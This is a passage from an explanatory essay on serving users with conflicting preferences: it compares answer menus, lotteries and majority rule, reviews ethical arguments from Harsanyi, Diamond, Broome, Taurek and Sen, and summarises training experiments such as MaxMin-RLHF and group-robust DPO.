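Whether a fixed menu does better than independent draws also depends on the population. In the 70/30 example, the fixed menu of A and B leaves nobody preferring another answer, while up to 11% of users prefer a rival to two independent draws at the equilibrium. In the three-answer cycle, independent draws do better. A fixed pair leaves 33% of users preferring the missing answer, two independent draws with equal probabilities leave 19% preferring any given answer, and a random choice among the three possible pairs leaves 11%. Unlike independent draws, choosing a whole menu at random can always do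 at least as well as the best fixed menu by this measure, because the developer could give that menu a probability of 100%.

### Longer menus

For long menus, drawing all the answers at once is inefficient. The bound 1 − t + t^k shrinks only in proportion to (log k)/k, because many of the later draws go to users whom earlier answers already cover. A better method chooses some of the answers first and then chooses the rest for the users who remain uncovered, repeating as necessary. Song and colleagues' distribution combined with this method gives a menu where, for any outside answer, the share of users who prefer it is at most

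4.91/k.

The limit of 4.91/k is 4.9% for 100 answers, compared with 5.5% when the developer draws them all at once. The formula is better only from about 60 answers, far more than most people would read, though it might still be useful if a program chose from the menu for the user. The best possible limit is at least 2/(k+1), so 4.91/k is within a factor of about two and a half of it.

### What a majority criterion leaves out

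In the 70/30 example, A alone is a Condorcet winning set, since only 30% of users prefer B. The five-answer theorem therefore doesn't require B to be on the menu. Even when the menu has five answers, 46.5% of users may prefer the same missing answer to all of them.

A longer menu protects groups that share a favourite, by the same reasoning as for independent draws. If the menu's limit is below 30%, it must include the favourite shared by any group of 30%. The proved bounds guarantee this with 11 answers, and the 4.91/k bound guarantees the same for a group of 5% with 99. The general guarantee for independent draws needs 33 answers for the larger group and 199 for the smaller, and only ensures that at least 90% of menus include the favourite. Fixed menus therefore protect such groups better, despite their weaker limits in the table.

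If a developer knows every user's favourite answer and only wants to include favourites shared by at least 5% of users, a menu of 20 answers is enough, because at most 20 answers can be that popular. But that menu might leave out a compromise that nearly everyone ranks second. The majority criterion counts support for such compromises, which makes it useful when favourites are scattered.

The criterion also compares the menu with only one outside answer at a time. In the ring of six answers, the menu of 3 and 6 is a Condorcet winning set, yet four of the six users prefer an answer that isn't on it. They don't count as a majority because no more than two of them prefer the same outside answer.

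Song and colleagues object that comparing an outside answer with only each user's favourite on the menu is too lenient for large committees, whose members act together. The objection matters less for a menu from which each user takes one answer, unless users often overlook the best one. A stricter standard would require that, for every outside answer, at least half of users prefer two or more menu answers to it. Song and colleagues' results imply that the smallest menu size that can always meet this standard is between five and 19 answers.

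## Ethical arguments about chances, choices and shared outcomes

Lotteries give the 30% a chance of getting B, and menus let them choose it. Whether either one spares them a sacrifice is an ethical question that philosophers and economists debated long before language models existed. Many of their examples concern scarce goods, such as a dose of medicine that can go to only one patient. A language model's answers aren't scarce in this way, because it can give B to one user and A to another. The comparison applies only when the model gives a single answer without knowing what the user wants, or when one outcome has to serve everyone.

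### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. It concerns gambles, meaning choices whose outcome is uncertain. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use these premises:

- How good a gamble is for a person depends on its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
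- How good a gamble is overall also depends on an expected utility, calculated from the overall value of each outcome.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's own version, as Mongin (1994) states it, needs only a weaker third premise, that gambles equally good for everyone are equally good overall.

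The proof for two people, Ann and Bob, is short. Let V(a, b) be the overall value when Ann gets a good answer a and Bob gets a good answer b. Let 0 stand for a useless answer, with V(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two ways of using a coin. One gives both people a good answer on heads and both a useless one on tails. The other gives only Ann a good answer on heads and only Bob a good answer on tails. Either way, each person has a 50% chance of a good answer, so the two gambles are equally good for both people and must be equally good overall:

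½ V(a, b) + ½ V(0, 0) = ½ V(a, 0) + ½ V(0, b).

Since V(0, 0) is zero, V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b), so the benefits to Ann and Bob add up. When Bob gets a useless answer whatever happens, only Ann's good is at stake, so V(a, 0) is proportional to her utility. Likewise, V(0, b) is proportional to Bob's. If swapping two people's levels of well-being also doesn't change overall value, everyone's utility gets the same weight.

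In the 70/30 example, if each user gets utility 1 from their favourite answer and 0 from the other, always giving A yields the highest average utility, so it is the best policy under Harsanyi's theorem. If each minority user cared more than 7/3 times as much as each majority user, always giving B would be best. Under the theorem, a lottery can tie with the best fixed answer but never beat it.

In his second argument, Harsanyi considers what a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. This observer would want the model to always answer A, because they would then have a 70% chance of getting the answer they prefer, compared with 58% if the model gave each answer in proportion to its support.

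Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem needn't measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that if utility rises more slowly than well-being, as a square root does, the theorem supports giving priority to people who are worse off. But this doesn't help the 30% on a single prompt. Each user still ends up at one of two levels, so if everyone starts equally well off, the sum is highest when the model always gives A.

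### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, rejected the premise that overall value follows expected utility. In his example, one unit of utility can go to either of two people. One option always gives it to the first person, and the other assigns it by coin toss.

| Coin | Fixed choice: first person | Fixed choice: second person | Coin toss: first person | Coin toss: second person |
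|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On heads, the fixed choice and the coin toss have the same result. On tails, the results are mirror images, and an impartial judge would consider them equally good. Expected utility theory then implies that the fixed choice and the coin toss are equally good overall. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a chance.

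One reply, which the philosopher John Broome developed in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, is to count fairness as part of the outcome. Losing a fair toss differs from being passed over without one, so the two outcomes on heads aren't the same, and expected utility theory no longer implies that the options are equally good. But it is hard to say how finely we should describe outcomes, and if we can always add distinctions to fit someone's preferences, expected utility theory rules nothing out.

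Another reply is that anyone who prefers tossing a coin to choosing outright would have to keep tossing. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The losing child points out that her mother prefers tossing a coin to handing over the treat, so she should toss again. The mother can answer that the child has already had a chance. Chatbot users can often get another try by asking for another answer. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of producing B, a user who prefers B has an 83% chance of getting it within five attempts. The mother has a reason to refuse, because another toss could take the treat from the other child, but this reason doesn't apply to private answers, since another attempt takes nothing from anyone.

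A utilitarian can also accept coin tosses for practical reasons, such as stopping a biased official from favouring friends. But a developer can avoid favouritism just as well by making the model always give the majority's answer.

Diamond's example has only one person on each side, so the toss costs nothing in total utility. In the 70/30 example it does, and anyone who accepts his objection must decide how much utility a fairer distribution of chances is worth. One approach is to assume that a person's first few percentage points of chance matter more than later ones. *The Value of Chance and the Satisfaction of Claims* (2019) uses an assumption of this kind to explain why lotteries are fair. The developer could then maximise the average of some function of each user's chance of getting their favourite. The result depends heavily on the function:

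| What the developer maximises | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance | 100% | 0% |
| Average square root of the chance | 84% | 16% |
| Average logarithm of the chance | 70% | 30% |
| The lowest chance any user has | 50% | 50% |

Harsanyi's rule, the proportional lottery and the even split, all shown in the table, differ in how much weight they give to an additional chance for people whose chances are low. Diamond's example provides a reason to give it some weight, but doesn't establish how much.

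### Fairness before and after the draw

Fairness before a draw concerns people's chances, and fairness after it concerns what they get. Diamond's fixed choice and coin toss differ only in fairness before the draw, since exactly one person benefits either way. The two gambles in Harsanyi's proof differ only in fairness after the draw. Ann and Bob have the same chances in both, but one gamble always treats them equally, while the other always leaves one of them with a useless answer. Someone who cares about this difference will reject Harsanyi's third premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers and economists who accept that premise when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles.

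A developer who wants to give A with probability 0.7 faces a similar choice. The model could draw an answer each time someone sends the prompt, or the developer could draw one answer and give it to everyone. Either way, a user who prefers B has a 30% chance of getting it, and on average 58% of users are satisfied. With separate draws, the satisfied share of a large population will be almost exactly 58%, but two people with the same preference may get different answers. A single draw treats everyone in a group alike, but there is a 70% chance that the whole minority gets A. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the two methods are equally good. People who object to arbitrary differences within a group may prefer the single draw, while those who fear that a whole group will lose may prefer separate draws.

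The political philosopher Spiekermann asks what anyone can say to the losers of a lottery to justify their position. After a public draw, the organiser can tell them that they had a fair chance. But a language model's user normally sees only the answer. A user who receives answer A cannot tell whether the model gave answer B a fair chance or never gives it, unless the user asks repeatedly or the developer publishes the probabilities.

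### Lotteries as partial fairness

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argued that utilitarianism doesn't adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice. In his own explanation, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims require equal treatment. A person has a claim to a good when others owe it to them, but there can be other reasons to provide it.

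On Broome's account, fairness is purely comparative. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, the perfectly fair course is to give it to neither. Broome treats the duty to satisfy claims as a separate requirement, which may justify giving the good to someone despite the unfairness. A lottery gives the two people equal chances but unequal outcomes. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that a lottery is therefore less fair than withholding the good but fairer than giving it directly to one of them.

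For a language model, withholding the good could mean refusing the prompt. A refusal treats the 70% and the 30% equally, so on this theory it is perfectly fair, but it helps nobody. A lottery satisfies some users but is less fair.

Critics, including the philosopher Tim Henning, object that a chance of getting something doesn't satisfy a claim to the thing itself, since someone who loses the draw still goes without it. Piller replies that giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, so Broome's argument doesn't depend on chances being valuable in themselves. On this interpretation, a lottery makes a minority user's loss fairer but doesn't reduce it.

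Broome suggests that when people's claims differ in strength, their chances should differ too. Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would still give the second person about one chance in a thousand, and Hooker sees nothing unfair in just giving the medicine to the first. Piller agrees about extreme cases but thinks Broome's theory can accommodate them. A lottery also risks the unfair result that the weaker claim wins. When the claims are in a ratio of 51 to 49, this risk matters less than taking away someone's 49% chance, so a lottery is fairer. When the ratio is 90 to 10, Piller would satisfy the stronger claim.

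Suppose A is a table and B is plain prose. The users who want B rely on screen readers that handle tables badly, while the rest merely like tables. Hooker and Piller would have good reason to favour always giving B, even though only 30% of users prefer it. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood argue that it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights for Broome's lotteries. Their objection is especially strong here because comparison data record which answer people chose but usually not why.

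It is also unclear whether users have a claim to the answers they prefer. Piller notes that needing an onion for dinner gives someone a claim on very few people. A paying customer may have a claim to a competent and honest answer, but not to one in their favourite style. Where users have no claim, Broome's theory gives no reason for a lottery, and the argument for always giving A becomes much stronger.

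### Whether numbers should count

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, considered a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. He argued that there is no obligation to save the five, though most people would, because each person stands to lose only their own life and no one suffers the loss of all five. He would toss a coin to show equal concern for all six.

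Bradley finds a general principle behind the coin toss: give each person the greatest chance compatible with everyone else having the same chance. Under this principle, the model in the 70/30 example should give A and B equally often, regardless of the groups' sizes. *A New Taurek Problem* points out that Taurek would toss a coin even between saving one life and saving five hundred, and Sanders considers one life against ten billion.

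The principle applies to individuals, so dividing the 30% into two groups that both want B doesn't change the result. But if a single user has a unique favourite, C, the model must give each of the three answers a third of the time. With a thousand different favourites, nobody has more than a 0.1% chance of getting theirs, however popular one of the answers is.

Another problem is that Taurek's coin toss can't mean that the options are equally good. He would toss a coin between saving Ann and saving Bob, and also between saving Ann and saving both Bob and Carol. If each toss meant that the options were equally good, saving Bob alone would be as good as saving Bob and Carol, but saving both is surely better. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices, which is a reason to reject it.

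Some philosophers think that both equal chances and the number of people saved matter. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that the value of equal chances can outweigh a small difference in numbers, such as 1,000,001 people against 1,000,000. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. On Broome's view, an even split is the fairest single-answer policy in the 70/30 example if all users have equal claims, but it satisfies only 50% of users, while always giving A satisfies 70%. Broome has no formula for deciding whether that loss outweighs the gain in fairness.

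Taurek's examples also involve death. If he is right that adding up other people's deaths can't outweigh one person's death, it doesn't follow that a model should toss a coin between two writing styles. A developer might reasonably favor the larger group when the losses are minor and still worry about each group's chances when the losses are serious.

### Lotteries weighted by group size

Another option is a lottery that gives the larger group better odds without guaranteeing that it wins. Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describe a choice between saving Able and saving both Baker and Charlie, and discuss whether each person could get one chance in three. If we draw one of the three names and save that person, Baker and Charlie survive with probability 2/3, because saving either one saves the other too. Jens Timmermann defended a lottery of this kind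 in 2004.

For language models, this is random dictatorship, in which users who want the same answer benefit from one another's chance of being drawn. Because the method doesn't require adding up losses, it may appeal to people who accept Taurek's argument but find it absurd to give a tiny group the same chance as a large one.

It is open to criticism from both sides. Users who prefer A have more than twice the chance of users who prefer B, although their claims may be equally strong, so Taurek's principle rules it out. Broome's conclusion that only a coin toss is fair rules it out too. A utilitarian will object that three times in ten it gives the answer fewer people want. The positions differ most when one group is very small:

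| Position | Split of 70/30 | Split of 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi, if everyone cares equally | Always A | Always A |
| Taurek | A 50% of the time | A 50% of the time |
| Lottery weighted by group size | A 70% of the time | A 99% of the time |
| Broome, if claims are equal | An even split is fairest, but the benefit of A may outweigh this | Always A, since the imbalance is greater than five to one |

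### Many prompts and many users

A popular model answers thousands of contested prompts, so the share of times it gives each kind of answer will be close to the probability of that answer. If a user prefers the minority answer to 1,000 prompts and the model has a 30% chance of giving it each time, the user will get it about 300 times, with a 95% chance of getting it between about 270 and 330 times. Few users would be very unlucky, so fair chances would lead to nearly fair outcomes.

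Whether the proportional lottery is better than majority rule depends on how often the same people are in the minority. Imagine 1,000 prompts that each divide users 70/30. If the same people are always in the 30%, majority rule never gives them the answer they prefer. But if each user is in the majority on 700 prompts and in the minority on 300, majority rule gives everyone their preferred answer 700 times, while the lottery gives it to them about 580 times. Developers therefore need to know whether people who disagree with the majority on one prompt also disagree on others, and they can't learn this from data that don't link each person's answers across prompts.

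If there is a permanent minority, the model could give B on a fixed 30% of prompts instead of answering at random, as people do when they take turns. Choosing the prompts that matter most to the minority would be better still. On any prompt where the 30% care three times as much as the 70%, giving B also produces more total utility, so Harsanyi would favor it too.

Repetition can also change the best policy under Harsanyi's theorem when everyone cares equally. Suppose a user's well-being depends on the share of prompts that the model answers as they wish, and utility is the square root of well-being. If a permanent minority makes up 30% of users, total utility is highest when the model gives the majority's answer on 84% of prompts and the minority's on 16%. The calculation is the same as for the square root of chances, but here the benefit comes from the answers people receive.

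None of this helps someone who asks only once. If a woman wants a religious eulogy and the model writes a secular one, the religious eulogies it wrote for other people don't make up for that. Taurek's point about losses also applies to gains, because nobody experiences the group's 30% average. She may be glad that the model doesn't ignore her religion, and someone who cares about the standing of a community could value that, but she still didn't get the eulogy she wanted.

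### Why private choices remove the conflict

Offering both a religious and a secular eulogy would give her what she wanted without taking anything from people who prefer secular ones. In the 70/30 example, offering both A and B can satisfy everyone, so the disagreement about lotteries no longer matters. Average utility rises from 0.7 to 1, everyone's equal claim is satisfied, and nobody has to choose which people to help, which was the choice that concerned Taurek. Being able to choose between the answers is therefore much better for a user than having a chance of getting the preferred one, provided that the user can recognise the better answer and doesn't mind the effort of choosing.

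The argument also requires that each answer matter only to the person who receives it. This can fail in at least three ways. Some people care about what others receive, some outcomes bind a whole group, and some answers harm people who didn't ask for them.

### People who object to what others receive

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, holds that people should decide some personal matters for themselves, such as the colour of their walls or whether they sleep on their backs, even if a "nosey" majority objects. Sen proved that a social rule can't always respect even a very weak form of this freedom if it also follows every unanimous preference. This holds even if only two people have the final say, each over a single pair of outcomes. For some combinations of preferences, every possible outcome is ruled out by either someone's right or a unanimous preference.

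His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |
| Prude | No one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

If Lewd may decide whether to read the book himself, Lewd reading it ranks above no one reading it. If Prude has the same right, no one reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by unanimity, Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it. The three rankings form a cycle.

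Suppose a language model offers Lewd and Prude a choice between an explicit story and a tame one. Lewd takes the explicit story and Prude the tame one, so each gets what he wants for himself. Yet both would prefer that Prude had the explicit story and Lewd the tame one. A model that offers a choice can therefore satisfy everyone's wishes about their own answers and still produce an outcome that everyone likes less than another.

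In a larger population, objections of this kind can remove the minority's option, because a large majority that is only mildly bothered can outweigh a small minority that cares a great deal about its own answers. Suppose that every user in the 70% gets utility 1 from A but loses c if the minority receives B. A menu gives an average utility of 1 − 0.7c, compared with 0.7 if the model always gives A. The menu is better only if c is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If the split is 95/5, it is better only if c is below about 0.05.

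Many philosophers and economists reply that such objections shouldn't count. Harsanyi himself wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's preferences about what they get from their preferences about what others get, and argued that counting the second kind can deny people equal treatment. If the developer ignores the majority's wishes about other people's answers, the menu again satisfies everyone in the 70/30 example.

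There are other ways out of Sen's paradox, each with limits. Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should sometimes give up a right when using it would leave them worse off. Lewd and Prude could also make a deal, though someone might then have to check that Prude reads the book. A common approach is to assume that people don't have the preferences that cause the paradox. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this isn't an easy solution for Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, Hun Chung has shown that the conflict can return when people are allowed to describe the same events in different ways.

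The hard part is deciding which objections to ignore. A person who dislikes the thought of strangers reading erotic stories seems to have no good complaint, but a parent who objects to a chatbot giving their teenager extreme diet advice clearly has one. Many cases are less clear. Someone may object to one-sided political answers because they dislike the opinions or because the people who read the answers also vote, and comparison data wouldn't separate these reasons. A developer who discards objections therefore makes a moral judgement about whose interests an answer affects, and the groups themselves may disagree about it.

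### Outcomes that bind everyone

*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) gives the example of a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. It can't always please all of them. If they disagree about the living room temperature, the robot can list 19, 21 and 23 degrees as options, but the room can have only one temperature, and whoever picks it decides for the others.

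The menu is then a list of candidates, and the family still needs a way to choose between them, which brings back all the problems of voting, including cycles and the incentive to exaggerate. The same is true when an AI agent books a restaurant for a group of friends, changes a program that a whole team uses, or drafts a company's position on a strike. The company can ask for ten drafts, but it will publish one, and employees who disagree with it can't choose another.

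In the 70/30 example, a menu of A and B therefore doesn't protect the 30% if the outcome is shared, because the group would get A if it voted. Harsanyi would approve of that result if everyone cares equally about the outcome, Taurek would toss a coin, and a lottery weighted by group size would select B three times in ten. These answers are the same as for a model limited to one response, but with a shared outcome nobody can avoid the conflict by asking again privately.

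Shared outcomes have some advantages. The people involved often know one another and make many decisions together, so a family can take turns, unlike strangers who each use a chatbot once. There may also be a compromise that everyone can accept, such as a temperature of 21 degrees. Neither advantage helps much with a single irreversible decision, such as whether to sell the house.

In the discussion of the household example, one commenter replied that AI could still improve the world in ways that would please almost everyone, such as curing cancer. The author agreed in principle but thought political polarisation made such agreement increasingly rare. Conflicts give a developer no reason to give up improvements that everyone wants, but those improvements don't settle what the robot should do when the family disagrees.

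### Answers that harm third parties

The same essay describes an AI that advises a military platoon near hostile forces. The lieutenant and the soldiers use its advice, but the results also affect enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians. If the AI offered three plans, it would give the lieutenant more choice without giving the civilians any.

Less dramatic examples are common. A landlord offered several versions of a lease clause may choose the one that is worst for tenants, and someone offered several reviews of a local restaurant may choose the one that contains a false accusation. In both cases, the user's satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the answer sacrificed anyone. Offering more answers can make things worse, since it gives the user more ways to benefit at someone else's expense.

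Outsiders harmed by an answer object to what it does to them, so their complaint differs from Prude's and would stand even if they never learned what the user had read. Harsanyi's sum includes their losses, and a liberal who ignores nosy preferences can still count their injuries. If B would seriously harm outsiders, there is a strong case for not offering it, even though 30% of users want it. The same reasoning applies to A, which 70% prefer, if A would do the harm.

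The percentages in the 70/30 example cover only people who use the model. Tenants or civilians who never send a prompt belong to neither group, so a policy can satisfy every user and still leave those people worse off.

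## Experiments that train one model for conflicting groups

Most experiments on conflicting preferences still give each user a single answer. Researchers change what the model is rewarded for in training, or what information it receives about the user, then measure how well it serves each group. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are old and small by current standards. Later work has focused on adapting answers to users, matching a population's opinions, and covering several views in one answer.

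### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues followed their theorem on the alignment gap with a training method, MaxMin-RLHF. Its first stage sorts annotators into groups by their choices. The developer decides how many groups to look for, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes all of that person's choices together most probable.
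2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from its own annotators.

The developer doesn't need to know who the annotators are, but must know which comparisons came from the same person.

The second stage trains one policy for everyone. At each step, the algorithm computes every group's average reward minus the KL penalty, finds the group with the lowest score, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

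Both groups can gain only from changes that both want, so in the 70/30 example this can leave the model unchanged. Suppose again that users get a reward of 1 for their preferred answer and 0 for the other, and that the starting model gives A and B equally often. Any move toward one answer lowers the other group's score, so the best policy keeps the even split and both groups score 0.50. With β = 1, ordinary RLHF gave them 0.58 and 0.39.

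In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The two preferences were compatible because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment. The experiment shows that training with a single reward can leave a small group's preference unmet even when meeting it wouldn't make the results worse for everyone else.

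Their larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and groups with opposing wishes. GPT-4 played the annotators, following a one-sentence instruction for each group:

| Dataset | Group A wants answers that are | Group B wants answers that are |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | easy for an elementary school student | clear only to a PhD student in the field |
| P2 | concise | very informative, with full background |
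| P3 | friendly and funny | unfriendly |

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Using P1, they first measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices as group B's share of the training data shrank:

| Users in group A per user in group B | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
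| 6 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

At ten to one, the reward model gives the higher reward to the answer the minority prefers less than half the time. Most of the drop comes as soon as the groups are no longer equal in size. The first row also shows that the groups agreed on some answers. If both judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them, because otherwise no single reward model could predict both groups' preferences so well.

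They then trained policies and compared each with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. GPT-4 was also the judge, and chose according to each group's preference. The table gives win rates in percent:

| Training | P1, A | P1, B | P2, A | P2, B | P3, A | P3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| One reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
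| One reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| One reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| One reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

A win rate above 50% means the judge preferred the trained model to the starting model. By this measure, MaxMin-RLHF left both groups better off in all three datasets, while training on the ten-to-one mix left every minority worse off. Opposing groups can both gain if the starting model's answers have faults that both dislike.

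With only 50 prompts, however, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so none of the figures in the table clearly differs from 50%. The averages across datasets are somewhat stronger evidence. Group B's average win rate is 57% under MaxMin-RLHF and 45% with the ten-to-one mix, a difference of about two standard errors if all the judgments are independent.

That comparison may also exaggerate the method's benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering an even mix of users, so the fairest baseline is the single reward trained on that mix. Against that baseline, group B gains 8, 2 and 3 points, and group A gains less than 2 points each time. Reliably detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 4,400 prompts. The clustering placed every user correctly after four rounds, but this would be harder if only five or six of the 60 users belonged to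 the minority.

### Groups that are harder to learn

A group can also do badly because the model finds its preferences difficult to learn. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, address this with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, DPO reduces the loss

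−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the model makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than it was under the starting model. At its exact optimum, DPO gives the same policy as RLHF.

Ramesh and colleagues add the user's group to the prompt and train the model to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. After every training example, the algorithm raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that depends on the loss, then rescales all the groups' weights so that they add up to one. Groups with persistently high losses therefore have more influence on the model.

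The experiment used Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions each. In each comparison, the preferred answer was the country's most popular option and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. The baseline used the same training, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, but without group weights. Averaged over five runs, the group weights lowered the highest loss among the countries and raised the lowest accuracy. The two countries whose weights increased during training were the ones whose answers the model had predicted worst at the start.

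Giving more weight to small groups doesn't always have the same effect as the method. In a simulation where groups differed in both size and how hard they were to learn, the method had a lower worst-group loss than a baseline that corrected only for size. Ramesh and colleagues warn that protecting the worst-off group often lowers the average or the best group's performance, and that the method offers little benefit when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

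Because the prompt names the country, the model can give Nigeria one answer and Japan another, though the countries still compete for influence over the model's parameters. People within a country have to share an answer. If 70% of Egyptians choose one option and 30% another, the training data always label the first as correct, so a method that protects the worst-off country can still ignore a minority in every country.

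### Matching the spread of opinions

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to preserve disagreement within a country. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, makes the model generate an opinion label first and then an answer that argues for that opinion. For a question about the European Union's response to climate change, for example, the label might be "very bad job".

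The first part of training adjusts the label probabilities to match the survey percentages. The second applies DPO to answers that follow a given label, so a comparison favouring a critical answer no longer cancels one favouring a supportive answer.

They trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote from GlobalOpinionQA questions. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's label probabilities and the survey percentages, which is zero for a perfect match. For Pythia-2.8B the averages were:

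| Country | Training on example answers | DPO | Yao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

Training the model in the first column with DPO made the match much worse. During training, the model increasingly favoured the right answer when that answer expressed the most common opinion, and the wrong answer when the right one expressed the least common opinion. This is preference collapse, in which a trained model nearly always gives the answer the majority prefers.

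However, the good match applies to the labels, and users read the text. GPT-4o checked whether each answer expressed the opinion the model had just chosen. For Pythia-2.8B trained with the new method, only 57% to 59% of answers did. That was better than the other two forms of training, but a model that picks a minority label 8% of the time may express the minority's opinion less often than that. Larger models would probably follow their own labels more reliably. Yao and colleagues also trained a separate model for each country, so their experiment shows how one model can represent disagreement within a group, but not how it can serve several groups.

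*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a collection of reward models without using opinion labels or groups. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so the paper adds one model at a time. It fits the first to the percentage of annotators who chose each answer, fits each later one to the errors that remain, and readjusts all the weights after each addition.

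The experiments started from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and used four datasets with several judgments per comparison:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average judgments per comparison | Average share choosing the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

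The judgments in PersonalLLM came from models, and those in the other three datasets came from people. The baseline was an ideal single reward model that always sides with the majority. In the 70/30 example, this model ranks A first with probability 1, but only 70% of users do, so its squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. Two reward models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reduce the error to zero. On held-out prompts, collections of two to four reward models beat the baseline on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

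The reward models also ranked answers differently from one another, though less so on the summaries in Reddit TL;DR. But the experiment trained no policies on these rewards, so it doesn't show what answers users would receive. The percentages are also rough when only four people judge a pair, because four people chosen at random from an evenly split population will all agree one time in eight.

### Putting several views in one answer

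Overton training teaches a model to present several views in one text. In an October 2026 survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani found that most research aimed to make models follow a specified perspective or match a distribution of opinions. The few eligible works on Overton pluralism considered only the population as a whole, so they didn't test whether an answer covers the views held within a particular country or subgroup.

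*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains a model to write such answers without being asked. The model lists perspectives on a situation and then summarises them. The data come from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and made sure every situation had at least five distinct perspectives.

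The model can earn up to 1.5 points for how many of the reference perspectives its answer covers, up to 0.3 for how distinct its listed perspectives are, and up to 0.2 for following the format. A separate model measures how similar two perspectives are, and each listed perspective can match only one reference, so the model can't earn credit twice for the same point.

Both safeguards mattered. On situations with five reference perspectives, a three-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 for coverage with the one-to-one matching and 39.4 without it. Without the reward for distinctness, answers kept getting longer during training, because the model could raise its coverage by writing more. But when distinctness counted as much as coverage, coverage fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

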